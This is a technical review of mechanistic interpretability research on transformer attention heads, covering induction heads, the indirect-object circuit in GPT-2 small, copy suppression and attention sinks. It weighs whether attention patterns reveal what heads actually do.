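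Reading heads one at a time may also fail for a reason unrelated to MLPs. *An OV-coherent toy model of attention head superposition* starts from the limitation behind "keep … in bay", which is that a head's OV circuit has no access to the current token. If a model has to learn more of these token combinations than it has heads, it may spread them over several heads. The heads' summed output would then be right, while each head's circuits would look muddled or suggest the wrong function. The equations would still hold, but a single head would be the wrong unit to interpret.

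Researchers soon changed how they identified induction heads because parameters and eigenvalues were much more complicated to analyze in models with MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues, whose team overlapped heavily with that of the 2021 paper, admitted that the earlier work had defined the term vaguely and applied it to a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms. They wanted to study models with up to 13 billion parameters and test whether these heads explain in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it processes more of a text. They therefore defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and whose output raises the attended token's logit. This definition still covers the head's output but no longer requires researchers to show how the head finds the match, so in large models the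 attention pattern again became the main evidence for the matching part of the claim.

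## The case that practice repeated them, and the case for patterns as hypotheses

Alexandre Variengien points out in *Some common confusion about induction heads* that when researchers identify induction heads by a score, the name can suggest more than the score measures. This is one reason to think that circuit analysis repeated the mistakes of 2019. Two others are that some researchers still offer heat maps as evidence for a mechanism, and that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network.

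### Two definitions of an induction head

Variengien pointed out that Anthropic's two papers define "induction head" differently. Elhage and colleagues (2021) define it as part of a mechanism, where it relies on a previous-token head to find its match. Olsson and colleagues (2022) define it as any head with the right behavior on repeated random tokens, and they measured that behavior with one score for attention and another for output.

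The mechanism produces the behavior, but other mechanisms may produce it too. Writers cause confusion when they explain the two-head mechanism and then cite results about heads selected by behavior, such as the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Variengien had met many people who wrongly believed that researchers had worked out the mechanism in large models. He concedes that neither Anthropic paper makes this combined claim, so his criticism applies mainly to people who cite them.

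Testing heads on random tokens rules out explanations based on familiar word sequences, but it also removes everything else a head might respond to. Variengien suspected that some heads do complicated processing on natural text and fall back on induction when nothing else is useful. Olsson and colleagues had found high-scoring heads that seem to help with translation by tracking the matching word in an earlier sentence in another language.

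Variengien's other example comes from a circuit in GPT-2 small that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had described. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Heads 9.6 and 9.9 (heads 6 and 9 of layer 9) are "name movers", which copy the correct name to the output. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, whose output reaches the name movers through another group of heads. All four rank in the top 10 percent on both induction measures, although the two pairs do different jobs at different stages of the circuit.

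The measures can miss heads too. In a comment under the essay, Variengien described an experiment that replaced the distant context a head received with unrelated text. Some heads in GPT-2 small depended heavily on distant context but scored low for induction, and it was unclear what they did.

Researchers still label heads by score. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by separate scores for previous-token and induction behavior, then labelled the top ten in each ranking, skipping heads that already had a label. Because the cutoff was a rank, a head could be labelled even if its score was low. They also compared the heads' parameters and found strong K-composition from previous-token heads, including head 4.11, to induction heads, as the mechanism requires. But head 4.11 also had high values with many other later heads, so its link to the induction heads is weak evidence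 for a dedicated circuit.

### A recent claim based on heat maps

Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, trained small transformers on an artificial task called FTCT (fragmented at training, chained at testing). Letters have numerical values, and fixed rules link some of these values. For example, B might always be A plus 1, and C might be B plus 2. During training, the model sees only short pieces of a chain, mixed with unrelated letters. At test time, it reads examples of a full chain and must then write the letters in the same order, with the right values.

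Yin and Wang proposed that the models copy the order of the letters with induction heads. They based this on heat maps from a model with three layers and three heads per layer. In the first layer, each comma attends to the two letters before it. In the second, a comma attends to the earlier comma that should hold information about the next letter to output. These patterns fit an induction circuit, but they do not show what information the vectors at the commas contain or what the heads write. Yin and Wang also averaged the weights over the heads in a layer, which makes it harder to attribute the copying to any one head.

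The paper contains other evidence, however. Yin and Wang compared models of different sizes on how often they wrote all the letters in the right order:

| Model | Order correct, training-type data | Order correct, full test chains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 0.870 | 0.768 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 0.138 | 0.776 |
| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.025 | 0.026 |

An induction circuit needs two layers, so the first column of results is what the explanation predicts. The second column is less favorable because a one-layer model with two heads got the order right on 78 percent of the test chains without any such circuit. Success on those chains is therefore not by itself evidence for induction heads. Yin and Wang also proved that a two-layer transformer could carry out the algorithm they proposed, but they acknowledged that this shows only that suitable parameters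 exist.

Their best experiment concerned a different step, in which the model works out a letter's value from an earlier letter's. They changed one number in the text and trained a linear function to recover the new number from the model's hidden state. It succeeded 74 to 84 percent of the time for the number that determined the answer, and 2 to 12 percent of the time for the others. This shows that the relevant number reached the position where the model needed it, which a heat map cannot show. The experiment does not test whether the model then used the number, and it gives no evidence about the induction heads.

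The study as a whole therefore draws on more than heat maps, but its claim about induction heads is based on heat maps and the comparison of model sizes. The main text reports no ablation of the heads, although the model has only nine and the test would have taken little compute. Yin and Wang also wrote that earlier work had identified the induction-head mechanism as "the direct cause" of in-context learning, which mixes definitions in the way Variengien had criticized.

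*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) is more cautious, warning that attention weights do not directly indicate which information a model uses. The paper examined cases in which a language model was told not to use a particular word. Where most failures occurred, attention to the forbidden word averaged 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when the model avoided it. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases.

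### Why the lessons of 2019 were easy to miss

Saphra and Wiegreffe gave a historical explanation for why researchers might repeat old mistakes. Wiegreffe had also co-written the 2019 reply to Jain and Wallace. Chris Olah had coined "mechanistic interpretability" in research on image models, to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps. When researchers in this field turned to language models in 2021, they did not build on the work of the natural language processing community, which already had similar aims. Until mid-2023 most of the new work appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers, and popular guides for newcomers often started their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. Newcomers could therefore easily miss the dispute over attention.

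Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that the newer community was repeating old debates, including the one about correlation and causation. But they credited the work on induction heads with explaining how pairs of heads interact, an advance on earlier studies, which had described heads one at a time. The historical explanation does not fit the 2021 Anthropic paper, which replied directly to the critics of attention. It is more plausible for researchers who later adopted the paper's vocabulary without its analysis of parameters.

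Calling a study "mechanistic" doesn't guarantee careful testing either. In its narrow technical sense, the word requires a claim about causes inside the model, but Saphra and Wiegreffe found that many recent papers use it more broadly for any inspection of a model's internals, which would include a heat map alone.

### Different patterns for the same task

The 2019 objection that other weights would have worked equally well also has a newer, stronger form. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied transformers trained on sequences of matched brackets, where "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to know the last opening bracket that is still unmatched. Earlier researchers had reported heads that attend to that bracket, as one would expect.

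Wen and colleagues worked out mathematically what a two-layer model needs. They assumed that the first layer records only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Now insert β extra matched pairs of the same kind into a text. These should not affect which bracket has to close next. Before normalization, the second layer's attention output is proportional to

v + βu

where v comes from the original text and u from one inserted pair. Normalization keeps only the direction of this vector. If u is not zero, that direction approaches the direction of u as β grows, and the information in v disappears. A model that is right at every length therefore needs u = 0, which means that the two brackets of a pair must cancel each other.

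Each bracket contributes its value vector multiplied by a factor that depends on its attention score. The pair cancels if the two value vectors point in opposite directions and the gap between the two scores compensates for any difference in the vectors' lengths. That gap must be the same for every closing bracket from which the model attends. This "balance condition" is the only restriction on the scores if the rest of the model is suitable.

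Even uniform attention satisfies the condition, because all its scores are equal. Suppose the model has read "( [ ]" and the values are p for the round bracket, q for the opening square bracket and −q for the closing one. Leaving out the marker at the start of the text, equal weights give

(p + q − q) / 3 = p / 3

This vector indicates that the round bracket is still unmatched, so the MLP that follows can predict ")". Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and these reached more than 99 percent accuracy. An attention heat map of such a model contains no information about how the model solves the task.

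Ordinary training also produced a variety of patterns. Wen and colleagues trained models from 40 random starting points and compared their attention patterns on one bracket sequence by summing the squared differences between entries. The average difference was 2.20 for models with information about position and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. All the trained models were at least 97 percent accurate on sequences like those in training, but they did much worse on sequences about 16 times as long.

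How much the patterns varied depended on the architecture. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer's output in one type of model to a simple code for bracket type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24. A model with less freedom may therefore learn similar patterns each time, although the patterns still varied with the code and the learning rate.

A clear attention pattern can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to reproduce its own input, which it did with more than 90 percent accuracy. Its head seemed to attend only to closing brackets, which doesn't help copy the other tokens. The model could do the task without the head because the residual stream already carries each token forward at its own position.

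Wen and colleagues criticized "myopic" methods, which examine one component at a time. They showed that individual weight matrices have a similar problem, because two transformers that compute different functions can share any given matrix. They said their results do not contradict circuit-level studies of particular models, which seems right. In the uniform model, for example, a researcher would be able to find the solution by examining the value vectors and the MLP, though not from the attention pattern.

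### Several explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations of a single network. They trained MLPs without attention to compute logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit.

One XOR network contained 85 circuits that each computed the function perfectly on their own. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that might implement them. They found 159 matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

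Those 159 matches had all passed a causal test. The researchers changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and found that the two always gave the same output. Passing this kind of test therefore does not show that an explanation is the only one.

The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. When they trained a network on several functions at once, the number fell, at least up to four functions.

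The implications for transformers are unclear. Apart from added noise, an XOR network has only four different inputs, so many explanations can fit them all. An explanation of an induction head has to fit far more varied text, which should rule out many alternatives. But a language model has far more components from which to build alternatives. Méloux and colleagues argued that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show that it does, which is reasonable given how quickly the number of explanations grew in their own models.

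### Whether the 2019 reply still works

Wiegreffe and Pinter had objected that no trained model had produced Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights, and that an explanation need not be the only one. The first objection does not apply here. In ordinary training, the bracket models learned the parameters that produce their varied attention patterns. Wen and colleagues imposed uniform attention on some models, but trained the rest of each model with that attention in place. Méloux and colleagues left the network unchanged and varied only the explanation.

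The bracket models are still a weaker challenge to circuit analysis than the XOR network is. If one model attends to the last unmatched bracket and another does not, a correct description of the first remains correct, but we can't infer from its attention pattern how transformers in general solve the task. The rival explanations of the XOR network, by contrast, describe the same parameters.

The second objection works only if the explanations are compatible. Two accounts can both be right if, for example, one is more detailed than the other. Méloux and colleagues excluded such cases by comparing explanations that had the same purpose and simplified the network in the same way but differed in the algorithm or its location. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a model may accept several such explanations. But Wiegreffe and Pinter had conceded that it is fair to require a unique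 explanation when the goal is to understand how a model gets from inputs to outputs. Circuit analysis usually has that goal, so their second objection does little to defend it.

### Patterns propose and interventions test

In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) took the middle position that attention patterns are a useful source of hypotheses, which researchers must then test by intervening on the model. For example, if a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, a researcher might guess that the head helps to predict repeated text. The researcher would then remove the head and see whether those predictions get worse, preferably by more than they do after removing matched control heads.

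The heat map of Wen and colleagues' copying model suggests that closing brackets matter, and removing the head would test that directly. But a researcher who chooses heads by their patterns may never test the ones that matter most. The uniform bracket model's pattern doesn't suggest a hypothesis, and Kadem and Zheng themselves noted that some critical heads have patterns that are hard to interpret.

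One of their main examples, a 2025 study by Basile and colleagues, selected heads by the vocabulary that best described their outputs, not by their attention patterns. Suppressing 32 heads associated with toxic language reduced toxic text by 34 to 51 percent, much more than suppressing randomly chosen heads. This is good evidence for testing heads by intervention, but it supports choosing them by what they write rather than where they attend.

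Kadem and Zheng's account of the 2019 dispute is also unreliable. They wrote that Wiegreffe and Pinter had shown that head ablation can validate attention as an explanation. None of Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests ablated heads, and their LSTM classifiers had only one attention layer, without separate heads to remove. Kadem and Zheng were correct that Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguished plausible explanations from faithful ones.

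Kadem and Zheng also credited Serrano and Smith with comparing heads in BERT, a transformer, when they had actually erased attention weights in text classifiers. Head ablation came from separate studies of transformers by Michel and colleagues and by Voita and colleagues, also in 2019. Kadem and Zheng made another error when they described head 9.9 of GPT-2 small as suppressing the right answer. Variengien, who co-wrote the study they cited for this, listed the head as a name mover, which promotes the right answer. These errors do not refute the middle position, but they mean it was not the agreed outcome of the 2019 dispute.

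### Where the three views differ

Somewhat simplified, the first view is that circuit analysis avoided the old mistakes because it derives a head's behavior from its parameters. The second is that researchers often skip that analysis and go back to relying on attention patterns. The third is that relying on patterns is acceptable as long as researchers follow up with an intervention. The three views disagree on five points.

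| Point of difference | Mistakes avoided | Mistakes repeated | Patterns as hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a head writes | Researchers can compute it from the OV circuit. | Researchers often infer it from where the head attends. | Removing the head reveals its effect on the output. |
| What a head reads | The parameters show which part of the attended vector the head uses. | The vector may contain information from many other tokens. | Patching can identify the information that matters. |
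| Whether pattern tracks function | It does when combined with the OV circuit and composition. | Different patterns can do the same job, and a clear pattern can be irrelevant. | It sometimes does, so each case needs a test. |
| How far results generalise | Mechanisms found in small models recur in large ones. | Scores on random tokens are weak evidence about natural text and large models. | Researchers should repeat the test on new inputs and models. |
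| What interventions prove | They support an account that already rests on the parameters. | Incompatible explanations can pass the same test. | They distinguish causes from correlations. |

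## Whether an attention pattern shows what a head does to the output

Two heads can attend to the same word and push the prediction in opposite directions. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) describe the best-documented example, from a circuit in GPT-2 small, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They selected heads by their effect on the output before examining the attention patterns, so their results show how much the patterns alone would have revealed.

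### The indirect-object circuit

The task is the one in Variengien's example. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object, because John is the giver. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. It preferred the right name in 99.3 percent of sentences.

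A person could solve the task by listing the names, discarding any that appears twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Main attention | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | From the token after the first "John" to the first "John" | Supply the keys for the induction heads |
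| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | From the second "John" to the token after the first | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From the last token to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From the last token to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
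| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | From the last token to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | From the last token to either name | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject of the sentence, John. The model makes its prediction at the last token, "to", so the early heads' signal about the repeated name must reach that token to affect the output. The S-inhibition heads carry the signal there and change the queries of the name movers, which then attend to "Mary" and copy it.

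### How path patching found the heads

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with a method they called path patching. To measure a head's direct effect on the prediction, they took three steps:

1. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and saved the output of every head.
2. They ran the original sentence again, but replaced one head's output with its output from the altered sentence. They held all the other heads at their original outputs.
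3. They measured the change in the logit difference.

Because the other heads could not change in response, any change must have reached the logits directly or through the MLP layers. The altered sentence had the same grammar, so the replacement removed the information about the names and kept most of the rest. The same method can find the heads that affect a later head's queries, keys or values. The researcher records how the patch changes one of these inputs, then runs the rest of the model with only that input altered.

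Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so these heads had been promoting the right name. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 had been working against it, since patching them sharply raised the logit difference.

### The same attention with opposite effects

The name movers gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. The negative name movers also attend to that name, and Wang and colleagues found that these heads resemble the name movers in every property tested, except that they write in the opposite direction. A reader looking only at a heat map would have no reason to separate the two classes.

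The OV circuit distinguishes name movers from negative name movers. Wang and colleagues took the vector for a name after the first MLP layer, applied a head's OV matrix as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result into logits. A head's copy score is the share of cases in which the name's logit was among the five highest. Each of the three name movers scored above 95 percent, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. For the negative name movers, the researchers reversed the sign of the OV matrix before computing the score, which was then 98 percent, compared with 12 percent for an average head.

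Suppose that two heads each give "Mary" a weight of 0.9. At full attention, one would change the logit of "Mary" by +3 and the other by −3. Their contributions are

0.9 × (+3) = +2.7

0.9 × (−3) = −2.7

The first head raises the odds of "Mary" relative to a word it doesn't affect by a factor of about 15, and the second lowers them by about the same factor.

Within a single name mover, however, the attention weight on a name correlated at more than 0.81 with how strongly the head wrote in that name's direction, measured over 500 sentences. Once the direction of a head's effect is known from its OV circuit, its attention pattern can therefore indicate how strong that effect is on a given input.

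The pattern is less informative when a head acts through other heads. From the last token, the S-inhibition heads gave the second "John" an average weight of 0.51, and their main effect was to reduce the name movers' attention to the first "John". When Wang and colleagues patched the path from these heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads' attention pattern alone could suggest instead that they copy "John" to the output.

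Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found how the S-inhibition heads make name mover 9.9 avoid a name. They split each head's OV matrix into 64 components that each write along a single direction, and found that one or two components per head accounted for most of the connection to the name mover. They then replaced a head's output with different multiples of its main component. For head 8.10, the sign of the multiple determined whether the name mover avoided the first or second name in the sentence. Components from randomly chosen heads had no such effect. The intervention set head 8.10's output directly, bypassing its attention, so the name mover's choice depended on what the head wrote.

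### Backup heads and tests of the whole circuit

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together by replacing the heads' outputs with averages over sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, although they had expected the model to fail at the task. Other heads had compensated for the loss. This is called self-repair, and it complicates ablation studies generally.

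The researchers labelled eight of these heads backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of them already attended and wrote much like name movers, though with small effects. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, and one favoured "John". The paper gives conflicting accounts of the eighth, head 9.7. The main text describes a head that attends to the second "John" and copies it, while the appendix says 9.7 attends there but writes against the name.

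To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues used three criteria:

- Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform like the full model when everything outside it is ablated. The circuit kept 87 percent of the logit difference.
- Completeness requires the circuit and the full model to remain alike after the same heads are removed from both. They did for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 percent of the original logit difference.
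- Minimality requires every head to matter at least when some others are missing. Each head passed, although some changed the result by only about 1 percent of the original logit difference.

An analyst who judged circuits only by faithfulness would have had no reason to look for the negative name movers, which oppose the answer. A smaller circuit without negative or backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the complete circuit, which was 0.46 away. Yet removing both negative heads from the complete circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, above the full model's 3.56. Removing only one gave 3.13 or 3.27, which suggests that each partly compensates when the other is removed.

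On this account, the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, so repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of cases in which the model rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" rose from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4 percent. This is a well-controlled test of the general procedure, though the researchers conceded that someone could have thought of such examples without knowing the circuit.

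### Copy suppression in head 10.7

Wang and colleagues speculated that negative name movers hedge against confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of these heads, 10.7, on ordinary web text and found a more specific explanation. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

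The same mechanism explains why head 10.7 attends to "Mary", the same word the name movers attend to. Head 10.7 attends to words that the model is about to repeat, and by layer 10 the name movers in layer 9 have already made "Mary" the likely answer.

McDougall and colleagues tested both halves of this account on the parameters. For the OV circuit, they computed what the head would write if it attended to a single token. For 84.70 percent of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten tokens whose logits fell most. On real text where the head attended strongly to a token, the figure was 78.24 percent.

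To test the QK circuit, the researchers used the vector that represents a predicted token as the query and compared it with the keys of all tokens in the vocabulary. In 95.72 percent of cases, the same token's key scored highest. GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both its embedding and its unembedding, so a head that only matches identical tokens might have produced the same result. The researchers therefore repeated the test with queries made from the token's input representation. The match was much weaker, which supports the claim that the head responds to what the model predicts.

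They then measured how much of the head's behaviour the account covers. They ablated everything in the head except the proposed mechanism, using two restrictions. One kept only the part of each written vector that lowers the attended token's own logit. The other kept only the contributions from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted at that point. They compared the resulting predictions with the original ones using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and calculated

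share explained = 1 − (divergence with the restricted head) / (divergence with the head's direct effect ablated)

The result was 76.9 percent, meaning that if ablating the head's direct effect shifts the predictions by 1 unit, restricting the head shifts them by only 0.231 units. This average over general web text is stronger evidence than a result on one type of sentence, where a head may perform only some of its functions.

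Restricting only the tokens preserved 95.2 percent of the effect, and restricting only what the head writes preserved 81.1 percent. Most of the unexplained effect was therefore lost in that second restriction. However, the tokens that passed the filter kept the attention weights the model had given them, so the experiment did not test whether the account predicts those weights. A stricter version, which rebuilt the queries from the predicted tokens, recovered less of the effect. The researchers acknowledged that they could not say exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

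On repeated random tokens, head 10.7 had the strongest tendency of any head in GPT-2 small to lower the logit of the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. A head that suppresses this prediction has to attend to the same token as an induction head that promotes it. An attention score alone would therefore count both as induction heads. The definition used by Olsson and colleagues excludes head 10.7 because it also requires an induction head to raise the attended token's logit.

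Copy suppression also explains part of the compensation in the indirect-object circuit. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads attend less to "Mary" and suppress it less, while backup heads attend more to "Mary" and raise its logit. The two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the compensation by later parts of the model. There is less evidence for larger models. The QK test identified two of the three most negative heads in GPT-2 medium, and the researchers saw weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, but they did not determine the mechanism in either.

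### Attention to the first token as a resting place

A head can also attend strongly to a position and copy almost no information from it. Softmax makes the attention weights add up to 1, so a head must attend somewhere even when no position is relevant. In many models it then attends to the first token, as the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied did when the current token had not appeared before. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

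GPT-2 small, the model with the indirect-object circuit, attends heavily to the first position. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, ran the model on 300 pieces of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. In layers 4 to 11, an average of 56.3 percent of the attention from tokens in the second half of a text went to the first position. If attention had been spread equally over all available positions, the first would have received about 3 percent.

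The word at the first position hardly affected the figure. When Ran-Milo and colleagues set the word's embedding to zero, leaving only its position information, the figure was 56.1 percent. When they instead gave the first token the position code of the second, it fell to 1.7 percent. A bright first column in a heat map of this model is therefore almost no evidence that the first word is important.

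*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* uses an approximation from earlier work to describe the effect on the output. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, then

head output ≈ (1 − A₀) × (weighted average of the other values)

where A₀ is the weight on the first token and the other weights are rescaled to add up to 1. As *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) points out, the weight on the first token then works like a gate. If A₀ rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while the rest of the pattern keeps its proportions, the output shrinks to a quarter of its size. So attention to the first token can matter a great deal, but by turning down everything else the head would have written.

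Recent counts suggest that first-token heads are normal in trained models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) classified the heads of three models with about a billion active parameters. At the end of training, 57.8 percent of heads in Pythia 1B, 75.8 percent in OLMoE 1B-7B and 80.9 percent in OLMo 1B counted as first-token heads, with none in the first two layers. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), cites a finding that 98 percent of heads in LLaMA and other models give their largest weight to the first token.

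The heads counted in these two figures do not necessarily give the first token most of their attention. Xu required the first token to receive at least 30 times as much attention as a baseline for other positions. If that baseline is the average weight on the other tokens of a 256-token text, a head meets the threshold by giving the first token about 11 percent of its attention.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested whether heads with high first-token attention affect a model's accuracy. The researchers removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Removing a head with high first-token attention left accuracy close to the baseline. Removing a head with low first-token attention had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy.

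This supports the idea of a resting place, but an exam score is a coarse measure, and other heads may compensate when one is removed. When Sok and colleagues removed a quarter of the components of Llama-3.1-8B, starting with the highest scores, average accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell only from 0.673 to 0.631, but perplexity, which measures error in predicting ordinary text, rose from 7.71 to 20.55. A head that rests on most inputs may still be useful on others.

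### Weighting attention by what the head writes

One correction is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head would write from that position. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* and applied it to BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions. Earlier researchers had found that BERT's heads attend heavily to a separator token that marks the end of a passage, but that changing this attention hardly affected the model's predictions.

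In 992 Wikipedia passages, the separator contributed little because its transformed vectors were short. The more weight a head gave the separator, the shorter the vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), although rarity was almost unrelated to attention (0.06). BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words largely by giving them shorter vectors, which an attention map does not show unless it is weighted by vector length.

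Value-weighted attention still does not distinguish a name mover from a negative name mover, because it uses a vector's length, which does not show whether the head raises or lowers the name's logit. The table compares three heads using invented numbers, and its last two columns refer to the logit of "Mary".

| Head | Attention weight | Length of transformed vector | Value-weighted attention | Effect at full attention | Actual contribution |
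|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends to "Mary" and raises it | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 | +3 | +2.7 |
| Attends to "Mary" and lowers it | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 | −3 | −2.7 |
| Rests on the first token | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

The correction identifies the resting head but gives the other two the same value. To tell those two apart, an analyst has to compare the direction of the vector each head writes with the unembedding vector for "Mary", as Wang and colleagues did. This comparison measures only a head's direct effect on the output, so it would miss most of the effect of an S-inhibition head, which changes the output by changing where other heads attend.

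### A probe that left out the write

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) compared attention with output while studying how induction heads form. The researchers estimated which training texts contribute most to a head's formation, then retrained small Pythia models with extra copies of those texts. The estimate depends on a probe, a formula that measures how well the head performs its function. Their main probe measured how strongly the head's output raises the logit of the token it should copy. This measure depends on both the QK and the OV circuit.

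They also tried the prefix-matching score, a probe based only on the QK circuit. The texts it selected promoted the induction head less effectively than those selected by the main probe. This would be expected if some texts mainly train the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes, because a probe that measures only attention cannot detect that effect. The experiment was about finding useful training data, so it is only indirect evidence about how to interpret a trained model.

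In another experiment, on Pythia-14M, Chen and colleagues ablated the target induction head and measured how far the correct token's logit fell. The size of the drop ranked their training runs in the same order as the attention-based prefix-matching score did. Attention was therefore a good proxy for the effect of a head already known to copy, which agrees with the correlation that Wang and colleagues found within the name movers. But neither result shows that an analyst can infer the direction of an unfamiliar head's effect from its attention.

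## Whether the attended token shows what information a head uses

An attention pattern labels each position with its token, but a head reads the residual stream at that position, which earlier heads and MLP layers have already added to. In the induction circuit, for example, the induction head attends to "Dursley" because an earlier head has recorded at that position that "Mr" came before it. The 2019 classifiers had the same problem, because their recurrent encoders mixed information from different words before the attention layer weighted them.

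Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much the vector at each position in BERT mixes information from different input tokens. For each position and layer, they computed how sensitive the vector was to small changes in each input token and converted the results into shares that add up to 100 percent. After the first layer, the input token at the same position had a median share of 30.6 percent. This median fell to 14.4 percent after the sixth layer and 10.7 percent after the last. In the last two layers, a different token had the largest share at 30 percent of positions.

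However, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to recover the input tokens from the last layer's vectors, and it picked the right token out of the sentence 93 percent of the time. A vector therefore usually still contains information about the token that labels it on a heat map. An analyst has to separate the vector into components to find out whether the head uses that information or something else in the vector.

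### Writing an attention score as a sum of feature pairs

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced QK attribution, which explains a head's attention scores, before softmax, in terms of features. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that tends to stand for one property, such as "this token is a first name". Researchers find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each vector from a few of them.

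Let x_q be the vector at the attending position and x_k the vector at the attended one. The autoencoder gives

x_q = Σ_i a_i f_i + r_q

x_k = Σ_j c_j f_j + r_k

where the f's are feature directions, and a_i and c_j measure how active each feature is at the two positions. The remainders r_q and r_k hold a constant term and whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Apart from a scaling constant, the score is x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, and multiplying this out gives

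score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i c_j (f_iᵀ W_QK f_j) + terms containing r_q or r_k

Each term in the double sum pairs a query-side feature with a key-side feature. If the query feature's activation is 2, the key feature's activation is 3 and the factor in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the same expansion to study the factor in brackets, which is the same for every text because it depends only on learned parameters.

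The Anthropic team's earlier attribution graphs traced how features influence one another. The team held the attention patterns fixed to keep those influences linear, so the graphs could not explain why a head attended where it did. For example, one prompt mentions visits to an Aunt Sally in its first sentence and breaks off in the second just after the word "Aunt", and the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 continues it with "Sally". The graph for this prompt showed that features at the first "Sally" raised the probability of "Sally" at the end, which is close to what an attention heat map would have shown.

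QK attribution showed that the score for attending to "Sally" came partly from features that match any name and partly from features that match the name of an aunt or uncle. The word "Sally" does not itself indicate an aunt. Kamath and colleagues traced that information to other heads, which had moved it from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". These heads serve as the previous-token head in the induction circuit, but the largest terms in their scores paired a "first name" feature at "Sally" with a feature for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", at the token before.

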